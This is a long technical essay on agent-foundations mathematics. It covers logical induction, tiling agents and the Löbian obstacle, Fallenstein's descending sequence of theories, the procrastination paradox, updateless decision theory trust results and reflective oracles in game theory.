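Some of the properties concern the probabilities a market assigns to statements about itself. For example, the day-n price of the sentence "on day n the price of this sentence is below 80 cents" tends to 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Another property is self-trust. Very roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will exceed 0.95, is at least 0.95. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust for a consistent system that reasons only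 by proof.

### Running time, particular days and decisions

The algorithm is an unbounded solution and far from usable in practice. It searches blindly through lists of prices, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists the traders and fractions. No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, how long a logical inductor would take to bring the sentence's price within that margin of 1 and keep it there if the sentence is a theorem. Such a program could also decide which sentences are provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the calculated time. The search finds a proof if the sentence is a theorem, and otherwise the price settles below 1, so the check eventually finds it outside a margin.

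The criterion also doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. You could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from finitely many bad days. The guarantees for the diagonal also describe only what happens as n grows, so they don't cover the probability assigned to a single conjecture this year.

One of the seventeen properties, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, requires a reasoner to become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of the law's instances, and eventually all of them. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

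You can't direct the algorithm to a particular question either. In the comments on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out the most interesting part, which is how a mathematician forms a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He thought analogies between fields were central to that process. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors, replied that a logical inductor will exploit any analogy expressible as two easily generated lists of statements whose truth is strongly correlated. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. I think his doubt is reasonable, but it applies to almost any formal account of analogy.

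 Nobody has to settle it to see that the criterion gives no advice on which statements to think about next.

Decisions raise a further problem. An agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill has to consider what would happen if it took the five, even when its program ensures that it takes the ten. In that case "the agent takes the five" is refutable, so its price tends to 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

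A later theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids part of this difficulty by judging choices on their results. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents, and has many hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended choice with a promised reward. To count as rational, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the promised reward. Such agents learn to value lotteries at their average reward, even lotteries that only look random. A theorem also describes which strategies they can settle on when they play against one another. As in logical induction, one condition refers to every efficient competitor, and the guarantees concern the long run.

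### Where the condition came from

Much of the criterion predates both algorithms. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Anyone who sells shares in a sentence and its negation for a total of 90 cents has accepted one. De Finetti's version is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can win with certainty. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 asked for a weaker standard, and in 2013 Scott Aaronson argued that any answer would have to involve computational complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues cite all of them and call the Dutch-book arguments a key inspiration. Their own contribution was to limit the bookmaker to polynomial time and finite risk.

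Game-theoretic probability, which derives the laws of chance from betting games, came closer still. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that an event has probability zero exactly when a gambler with a finite stake could become infinitely rich if it happened. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proved that a forecaster can always choose probabilities that prevent a given continuous betting strategy from making money. This is very nearly the single-trader step in the existence proof. The related-work survey in *Logical Induction* omits this result, and the team arrived at continuity separately, when Taylor pointed out that a trick from reflective oracles (idealised devices that let agents predict agents like themselves) would also work here. A specialist in betting games might therefore have found the criterion without seeing the Benford algorithm.

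Garrabrant's work on the two algorithms helped him find the unifying condition mainly in an indirect way. His attempts to build something that passed the Benford test gave him an exact statement of what passing meant, and the ugly algorithm showed that passing was possible. He could then ask what that property had in common with coherence in the limit. He did not find the condition by analyzing the algorithms' components, and no part of the scoring rule from March 2015 survives in the final theory. The sleeping experts were closer to that theory, since a forecaster that may stay silent resembles a trader that may stay out of the market.

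On the four questions, this case does better than any of the mathematical ones except perhaps aperiodic tiles. The two properties had seemed hard to combine, though nobody had proved them incompatible. Almost everything in the Benford algorithm was arbitrary. Eleven months later, the same people, working on the same problem, found a short general condition with endless instances. The condition still involves some arbitrary choices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that one could replace polynomial time with a stricter limit, which would give faster but less capable inductors, and that their exact class of continuous strategies is somewhat arbitrary. The algorithm that proves the condition achievable is still a toy existence proof, with an arbitrary list of traders, arbitrary weights and a blind search for prices.

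## Agents that trust their successors: the descending sequence of theories

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities, though never completely. An agent that acts only on proofs needs complete trust, and Löb's theorem seems to let it trust only successors with weaker axioms than its own. In December 2013 Benja Fallenstein wrote up an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next consistent and none of which proves anything false. The sequence shows that this trust can continue forever, but the construction depends on a trick that few people would want in a real agent.

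### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem earlier that year, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. Building another agent also counts as an action. The parent has to approve the child without predicting each of its decisions, a requirement Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle.

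Suppose the child follows the same rule with the same theory, T. By reading the child's program, the parent can prove that if the child takes an action b, then T proves that b leads to G. The parent must then infer "b leads to G" from "T proves that b leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves that b leads to G. The parent would therefore have to approve each of the child's possible actions separately, contrary to the Vingean principle.

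Giving each successor weaker axioms solves this for a limited number of generations. Let PA+1 be PA together with axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, let PA+2 add the same axioms about PA+1, and so on. An agent using PA+100 can trust a child that uses PA+99, which can trust a child that uses PA+98, but the hundredth descendant uses plain PA, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its child to use. Each descendant can also prove less than its parent. For example, PA proves every individual case of Goodstein's theorem, but proving that the theorem holds for all numbers requires PA+1.

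Continuing the numbering into the infinite ordinals doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent that uses PA+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, must give its child PA+n for some finite n, and the line ends n generations later.

### A sequence with no last member

The countdown stops because it reaches a last theory, so one might try a sequence that has none. Let T_0 be PA plus the axiom that T_1 is consistent, T_1 be PA plus the axiom that T_2 is consistent, and so on without end. Löb's theorem again implies that all these theories are inconsistent.

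Let S be the statement that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, and suppose that PA proves S. Each T_n includes PA, so it proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent, which contradicts its extra axiom. Every T_n is then inconsistent, so S is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S. PA proves only true statements, so S is true.

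Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair that came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop. The participants wrote seven short notes during the workshop or within days of it, because, as *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains, earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. The repair adds a condition to each axiom:

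T_n = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent"

Logicians code proofs as whole numbers, much as a computer stores a text file as a string of digits. A program can decode any number n and check whether it represents a valid ZFC proof of a contradiction. The rest of the axiom applies only when its "if" condition holds.

If ZFC is consistent, then 5 does not code a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, and PA can prove this by a finite check. So T_5 proves that its guard holds, and with the extra axiom it proves that T_6 is consistent. The same argument works for any other number.

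The argument against the unguarded sequence works only if PA can prove that every T_n proves the next theory consistent. PA can prove this for specific values of n, such as 5 or five million. To prove it for all n in the same way, PA would have to prove that no number codes a contradiction in ZFC, which means proving that ZFC is consistent. PA can't do that, since it can't prove even its own consistency.

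The definition is circular, since T_0 mentions T_1, which mentions T_2, and there is no last theory to start from. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon (2013) reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that the theories are well-defined despite this circularity. A single program can list the axioms of T_n for any n, referring to its own code wherever an axiom mentions T_(n+1).

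Any two sequences that PA can recognise as fitting the definition are also equivalent. Suppose PA proved their equivalence. Then every theory in either sequence would prove it too, so "provable in the first sequence" and "provable in the second" would be interchangeable in its axioms, which would make the sequences equivalent. PA therefore again proves that if the equivalence is provable, then it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the equivalence.

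### Why the theories are consistent

Fallenstein's consistency proof starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Say 3 is the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can prove this, so the "if" part of T_3's extra axiom is false and T_3 is just PA. The "if" part of T_2's axiom is still true, so T_2 is PA plus "PA is consistent". T_1 is then PA plus "T_2 is consistent", and T_0 is PA plus "T_1 is consistent". ZFC proves that theories built up from PA like this are consistent, whatever the smallest number is. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent.

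Equivalently, ZFC proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. Now suppose T_0 is inconsistent. ZFC can prove this by verifying the contradiction in T_0, so ZFC proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T_0.

The consistency of the other theories follows from that of T_0. If T_1 were inconsistent, T_0 could prove that it is, but T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, so T_0 would be inconsistent too. The same argument applies to T_1 and T_2, and so on through the sequence. The theories are also sound, because each adds only one axiom to PA, and we now know that this axiom is true.

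### Goals that survive the descent

A consistent theory can still be unsound, but if it includes PA, it cannot prove a false Π₁ statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "no whole number has property X", where a program can check X for any given number. If such a statement is false, some number has the property, and PA proves that it does, which refutes the statement. This argument can be carried out in T_n, so T_n proves that every Π₁ statement provable in T_(n+1) is true.

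"The world is never destroyed" is a Π₁ statement if a program can compute whether the world still exists at any given time. An agent that uses T_0 and has this goal can build a child that uses T_1, because T_0 proves that any action T_1 proves safe really is safe. The child can build an agent that uses T_2, and this can continue indefinitely.

"Somebody will eventually cure malaria" is a different kind of goal because it asserts that there is a time with a certain property. A consistent theory can prove such a statement even when it is false. T_0 can prove only that T_1 is consistent, which isn't enough to establish that what T_1 proves about malaria is true.

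The theories get weaker along the sequence. T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves, and also that T_(n+1) is consistent, which T_(n+1) can't prove. Fallenstein argues that the loss is mild as measured by the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. It is roughly how far into the infinite ordinals the theory can justify proofs by induction. These ordinals never increase along the sequence, and they can't decrease forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every T_n has the same ordinal as PA but had no time to check.

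The choice of ZFC is arbitrary, and any other sufficiently strong theory would work equally well. The thousandth generation can trust the next only because the number 1,000 happens not to code a contradiction in set theory, a fact unrelated to the successor's design. In a closing remark, Fallenstein replaced ZFC with T_0 itself, so that the guard becomes the statement that n does not code a contradiction in T_0. Anyone who believes in the consistency of PA, of PA plus "PA is consistent", and of all the further theories made by repeating that step then has to accept the whole sequence. This removes the outside theory, but the guard is still a statement chosen because PA can prove it for each individual number but not for all numbers at once.

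### Why full trust leads to procrastination

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already used a guard in their own paper. In their sequence, the axioms of T_n state that if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever T_(n+1) proves is true. This guarantee would cover every goal, including the cure for malaria. The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound, because T_0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC. An agent using T_0 would still be certain that such a number existed, no matter how many numbers it checked without finding one.

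MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox* among the results of the December workshop. The paradox shows that a better guard could not have kept that sequence sound. It involves a line of agents, one for each day, whose shared goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Agent n leaves the button alone if T_n proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

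Suppose each theory proves that everything provable in the next is true. Then T_n proves that some agent after agent n presses the button. Either agent n+1 presses it, or T_(n+1) proves that a later agent will, and T_n proves that whatever T_(n+1) proves is true. Agent n finds this proof and does nothing. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood.

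It follows that in no computable sequence of sound theories can each theory prove the full soundness of the next. Fallenstein's sequence avoids the paradox because each theory proves the next one sound only for Π₁ statements, and "a later agent will press the button" is not a Π₁ statement.

Researchers also tried using the ZFC guard in a theory of truth. Alfred Tarski had shown that a language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, and the usual remedy is a sequence of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that use earlier ones. The proposal reversed the order, so that each predicate applied to sentences using later ones, and relied on the guard to prevent a contradiction. It failed on Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false. The theory proves each sentence false. But if they are all false,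 then each one is true, because all the later ones are false, so the theory is unsound.

### A counter of unknown size

Fallenstein's other approach, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and child use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the extra axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement φ, then φ is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

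These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially because their "if" part is false. Suppose they hold when κ is 6. Then every theorem of the theory is true when κ is 6. When κ is 7, the axioms require every theorem to be true with 6 in place of κ, which we have just shown. So they hold for 7, and by the same step for 8 and every later number.

An agent of this kind takes an action only if it can prove that the world will be safe for κ steps. Its child proves the same about its own actions, and the parent can conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the child takes over, or κ steps including the parent's own. The agent can't justify a plan that ends in disaster at step 1,000, because the theory allows κ to be 1,001.

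No theory in this construction is weaker than its predecessor, and the construction doesn't use an outside theory like ZFC. But κ has no meaning in the agent's world. The agent also can't rule out that its descendants' reasoning will become unreliable once the counter reaches 0, and it accepts this only because its goal doesn't cover anything after that point. The goal must also be divisible into steps, which allows "never destroy the world" but excludes "cure malaria eventually".

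"Fallenstein's Monster", which Soares wrote up for the same collection of notes, presents a more powerful version of the technique. It combines parametric polymorphism with ordinals and can handle a goal like "do this eventually, but you may choose the deadline later". A counter that starts at ω can first drop to any finite number, however large, and from there it can only fall. The agents can therefore delay choosing a deadline, but not forever, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Some goals still don't fit this form. Soares considered the write-up unpolished and expected a fuller account to follow, but the Monster doesn't seem to have led to a cleaner theory.

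Work on parametric polymorphism continued somewhat longer. Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, then adapted the proof to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and simplified the conditions it needs. The agent in that paper is a meliorizer, which departs from a fallback plan only for an alternative it can prove is better.

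Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later built a version into a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported MIRI, says it is intended for software that installs a new version of itself only after analysing it. In a reply that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said it had selected their paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover.

### Trust without proofs

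Agents that weigh probabilities may not face the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had no positive result about tiling. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some positive results in *Understanding Trust*, in the form of what they call mathematical sketches. Their agent maximises expected utility, and it trusts its later self if it does not want to modify that self.

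The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before you learned what situation you were in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Agents that would pay gain $45 on average. Agents that follow the two best-known decision theories refuse once they see heads, so before the toss they would want to modify themselves to pay. A UDT agent already pays, so it doesn't have this reason to modify itself.

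Dai's second version of UDT chooses a whole policy, a complete table of what to do after each possible observation. Demski and colleagues first prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. Under that condition, any policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it. The proof takes a few lines, but it doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle, because an agent that has planned every later decision doesn't need to trust anyone.

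Dai's first version chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude cases like this one.

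The main theorem makes five assumptions:

1. A self-modification fixes exactly one later choice, and that choice can't be another self-modification.
2. Modifying yourself is worth the same as only pretending to, given that you would make the later choice anyway.
3. The agent values leaving the later choice to its own calculation of the best pair of actions at least as highly as the best pair it could name.
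4. It is certain that the later action which looks best on its own is also the later half of that best pair.
5. It knows that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot can solder its circuits today so that it will press green tomorrow. By the second assumption, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder today and pressing green tomorrow, which is worth no more than the best pair of actions for the two days. By the third, the robot expects to do at least as well by leaving the second action of that pair to its own calculation. It can conclude from the last two assumptions that it will choose that action anyway. So some ordinary action today is worth at least as much as soldering.

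This theorem respects the Vingean principle in form, since the robot doesn't need to know which button it will press. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the principle. They also concede that the limits on self-modification are severe, and that modeling the agent's expectations about its own expectations would require a theory of probabilistic self-reference.

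They hope to replace such assumptions with a version of logical induction. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent following UDT does what it would have committed to at the outset, which is a bad policy if its initial probabilities were arbitrary.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a sequel, weakens the third assumption. The agent may now value leaving the later choice to its own calculation up to some amount ε less than it values the best pair it could name. This shortfall does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. If the agent learns as the theory of bounded inductive rationality describes, the average shortfall over many rounds tends to zero.

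One form of this result assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. A second form drops that assumption but requires the agent to try every pair of choices infinitely often, though more and more rarely, which an agent that acts only once can't do. In both forms, a self-modification still changes just one later choice. The sequel leaves open what happens when the successor has a separate system of beliefs.

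### Descending sequences in proof theory

Logicians knew about descending sequences of theories before MIRI took an interest in them. They compare theories by consistency strength. A theory S is no stronger than T if a fixed base theory proves that S is consistent if T is. The theories mathematicians use in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, seem to form a single line under this comparison, with no endless descent. Endless descents do exist among formal theories in general. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, calls this folklore and notes that all the known examples are ad hoc, made with self-reference "and other logical tricks".

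Walsh proved that endless descents are impossible under a stronger kind of trust. The theorem concerns second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. A Π¹₁ statement asserts that every set of whole numbers has some property expressible in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a Π¹₁ statement can assert that a given ordering of the whole numbers contains no infinite descending sequence. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ statement it proves is true. Walsh showed that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, all extending a standard base theory called ACA₀, in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound.

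The proof uses the fact that a Π¹₁-sound theory can't refute a true claim that some set exists, and that an infinite sequence of theories can be coded as a set. Suppose there were a forbidden sequence T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. Then T_0 couldn't refute the existence of the sequence that starts at T_1, and T_0 proves that T_1 is Π¹₁-sound. So ACA₀ plus "there is a forbidden sequence" is consistent. We derived this using only ACA₀ and the existence of a forbidden sequence, so the combined theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and no forbidden sequence exists.

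For tiling agents, this means that no guard can strengthen the trust in Fallenstein's sequence very far. Walsh's theorem also lets logicians rank each Π¹₁-sound theory by how long a descent can start from it. This ranking is a principled account of when trust has to end, and for theories slightly stronger than ACA₀, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal.

Walsh wanted to explain why natural theories fall into a single order of strength, which is hard to state as a theorem because nobody has a definition of "natural". One result, which resembles Martin's conjecture, concerns computable operations that strengthen finitely axiomatised theories and never reverse their order of strength. In the limit, any such operation is either as weak as adding nothing or at least as strong as adding the statement that the theory is consistent.

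The set theorist Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, doubts that there is anything to explain. Many set theorists dismiss the sentences behind the formal counterexamples as "logic-game trickery", so Hamkins looks for counterexamples that are harder to dismiss. He uses what he calls cautious enumerations. A cautious enumeration of ZFC lists the usual axioms but changes if they are found to have led to something false. If this never happens, it lists the same axioms as before. But a theory's consistency statement depends on both its axioms and how they are described, so the cautious description can have a different consistency strength. With such descriptions, Hamkins obtains theories that can't be compared in strength, and infinite sequences of theories that descend in strength.

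This caution looks much like Fallenstein's guard, since in both cases an axiom loses its force once somebody finds a specific bad proof. Hamkins argues that behaving this way is natural for a careful mathematician. He adds that self-reference is common in respectable set theory. He also argues that the main tools for studying very strong theories provably can't reveal theories of incomparable strength, so the neat line may partly reflect which examples people can find. He wants set theorists to give up "empty naturality talk" and name the exact features they like or dislike.

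We learn little from calling Fallenstein's sequence contrived. A more precise complaint is that you can replace ZFC with many other theories without changing anything about the agents, so the guard can't be what makes a successor trustworthy.

### What the sequence led to

Fallenstein's sequence combines sound reasoning, trust in a successor, and an endless line of successors, a combination that Löb's theorem had seemed to rule out. It avoids the Löbian argument's assumption that parent and child use the same theory. The procrastination paradox shows why the trust cannot extend to full soundness. The construction succeeded as a toy existence proof because it led researchers to separate trust in a successor's consistency from trust in everything it proves.

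Nothing better ever replaced the arbitrary parts. Parametric polymorphism suggests a common pattern, in which the agent's trust depends on a condition that it can't prove will always hold, although we can see from outside that it does. The pattern has at least two instances, but it is a method for getting around Löb's theorem and doesn't explain what makes a successor worth trusting. An agent that followed it would still trust its successor because of a number unrelated to that successor.

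The more general results came from elsewhere. Walsh and Hamkins started from logical folklore and from set theorists' puzzlement about natural theories, and neither seems to have drawn on the MIRI notes. Demski and colleagues took the question, the word "tiling" and the Vingean principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, but their proofs use no guard or counter. They credit their approach to Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen, who worked on it during an internship at MIRI. Their theorems came about eleven years after the descending sequence and rest on assumptions about the agent's beliefs that are nearly as strong as the trust the theorems are meant to justify.

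## Reflective oracles: agents that can predict agents like themselves

Fallenstein's descending theories let an agent trust its successor, but the successor never has to predict its parent. Two agents that act at the same time have to predict each other, and they cannot do so by simulation because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. A reflective oracle is an idealised source of answers that avoids this regress by answering some questions at random. No computer can run one exactly, but within a year of publication the idea had led to a theorem that game theorists had wanted since 1993.

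### Why AIXI can't model another AIXI

AIXI's predictor is a mixture of all the environments that programs can generate, and no program can compute it. If one could, a second program could run the predictor and output, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives less than a 60% chance. Such a bit always exists, because the probabilities of the two bits can't add up to more than 100%. The second program belongs to the mixture, so the predictor should learn its sequence, but it never would. A predictor that learns every computable sequence is therefore not computable, and the mixture doesn't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

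Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct repair, letting the agent predict its own actions and its observations as one sequence. They considered a world that repeats each action back to the agent. Some sequences of actions prevent the predictor from ever learning this rule, although nobody knows whether the agent would choose them.

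Adding an ordinary oracle does not solve the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with that oracle.

Game theorists had a version of the same problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about one another come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof assumes that each player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are using. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

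*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. If you add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

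### A probability that almost knows itself

The first step towards a solution came from logic. Tarski's theorem states that a language of arithmetic can't define its own truth, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

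They added a symbol P to the language, meaning "the probability of", and looked for coherent probabilities for all sentences, including those that mention P. These probabilities had to satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

One example is the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 0.3". If its probability were below 0.3, the principle would give the sentence probability 1. If its probability were above 0.3, the principle would give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.3. The principle then gives probability 1 to "it is between 0.299 and 0.301", and to every narrower range around 0.3, but it doesn't determine which side of 0.3 the value is on.

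This small uncertainty is essential. If the principle also covered "at least 0.3", the sentence would get probability 0, and the contradiction would return.

The existence proof maps each coherent assignment of probabilities, A, to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about A. This set is never empty, because we can interpret the symbol P as A and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. It remains to show that some assignment belongs to its own set.

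An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists under two main conditions. First, a mixture of two members of a set must also be a member, which is easy to check. Second, membership must be preserved under limits. This holds because a strict inequality that is true for A is also true for every assignment close enough to A. The theorem gives no way to compute the probabilities.

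Christiano had the idea, and others helped develop it at a series of workshops, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Yudkowsky recalled that the four of them spent a week proving that version after version either couldn't work or wouldn't help with self-modifying AI. They found a version that seemed to work a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thought they would have ended up with more impossibility results if they hadn't believed that a rational agent should be able to reason about itself this way.

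### The machine that does the opposite

Fallenstein and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs. A reflective oracle takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds, independently on each call.

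Now suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 80% of the time, the machine outputs 1 only 20% of the time, so the oracle should always answer no. But if it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the oracle should always answer yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The machine then outputs 1 half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomise.

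A machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers restricts the oracle less. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or give each answer half the time. All three are consistent, so there are many different reflective oracles.

One more rule covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle answers as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, which divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. Every program then gives output probabilities that sum to 1, so a list of all programs is also a list of hypotheses.

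To prove that a reflective oracle exists, imagine two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. A program stopped partway through counts as a program too. Three kinds of rule turn a pair of tables into a new pair:

- If a program is about to toss a fair coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two programs it may become.
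- If it is about to consult the oracle, its new entry is the same kind of average, weighted by the probability of a yes.
- The new entry for a query is 1 if the program's probability is above p, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if the rules can leave both tables unchanged. If the rules fixed the oracle's answer when a machine's probability of outputting 1 equals the query's threshold, the entry for that query would jump from 0 to 1 there, and a machine that asks the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite would have no consistent entry. Because the rules let the oracle randomize with any probability at equality, Kakutani's theorem applies again and guarantees that such a pair exists.

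### Choosing an oracle means choosing an equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which we rescale to u₀ = 0.8 and u₁ = 0.6 so that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. We write a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which here is 0.4. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. If the payoffs were equal, the oracle could answer at random, and the agent would get the same amount either way.

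The payoffs may depend on other agents of the same kind. E can safely run those agents because each one makes a single call to the oracle and then stops.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the second player showed heads 60% of the time, the first would always show heads, so the second would always show tails instead. The only stable outcome is for both to show heads half the time, and their randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

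Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. These agents treat other players as an ordinary part of the environment, whereas standard game theory starts with a list of players.

For any Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Suppose two drivers only care about keeping to the same side of the road. They can both keep left, both keep right, or each toss a coin to choose a side. All three are equilibria, and the oracle determines which one they play. The theory has no rule for choosing among them, even though the drivers crash half the time if they toss coins.

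### The grain-of-truth theorem

Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem by using the class of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy, as well as the strategies of agents that start with beliefs spread over the whole class and act optimally given those beliefs.

Such an agent has to do two things that an ordinary program can't. First, it has to mix the predictions of all programs, including those that never stop, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. Second, it has to choose the better of two actions. An ordinary program can calculate the value of each action more and more precisely, but if the values are equal, it may never determine that and so may never choose. With the oracle, the agent can choose after one query.

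They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, the program considers the first k queries and rounds the probability of a yes to a multiple of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects any set of answers that already breaks the rules. If it rejects every refinement of the current answers, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has finitely many options, so every early answer eventually stops changing.

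Reflective oracles therefore can't be used to decide the halting problem. If they could, a program could use the halting answers to calculate how this oracle would respond to a query, without making the query. The program could then reliably do the opposite of what the oracle predicts about it, which is impossible.

Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI built on these oracles is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency. It is in one respect easier to compute than AIXI, for which nobody has found a comparable approximation. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which they call a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

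A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. The second could easily do better, but it began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so it never tests that belief.

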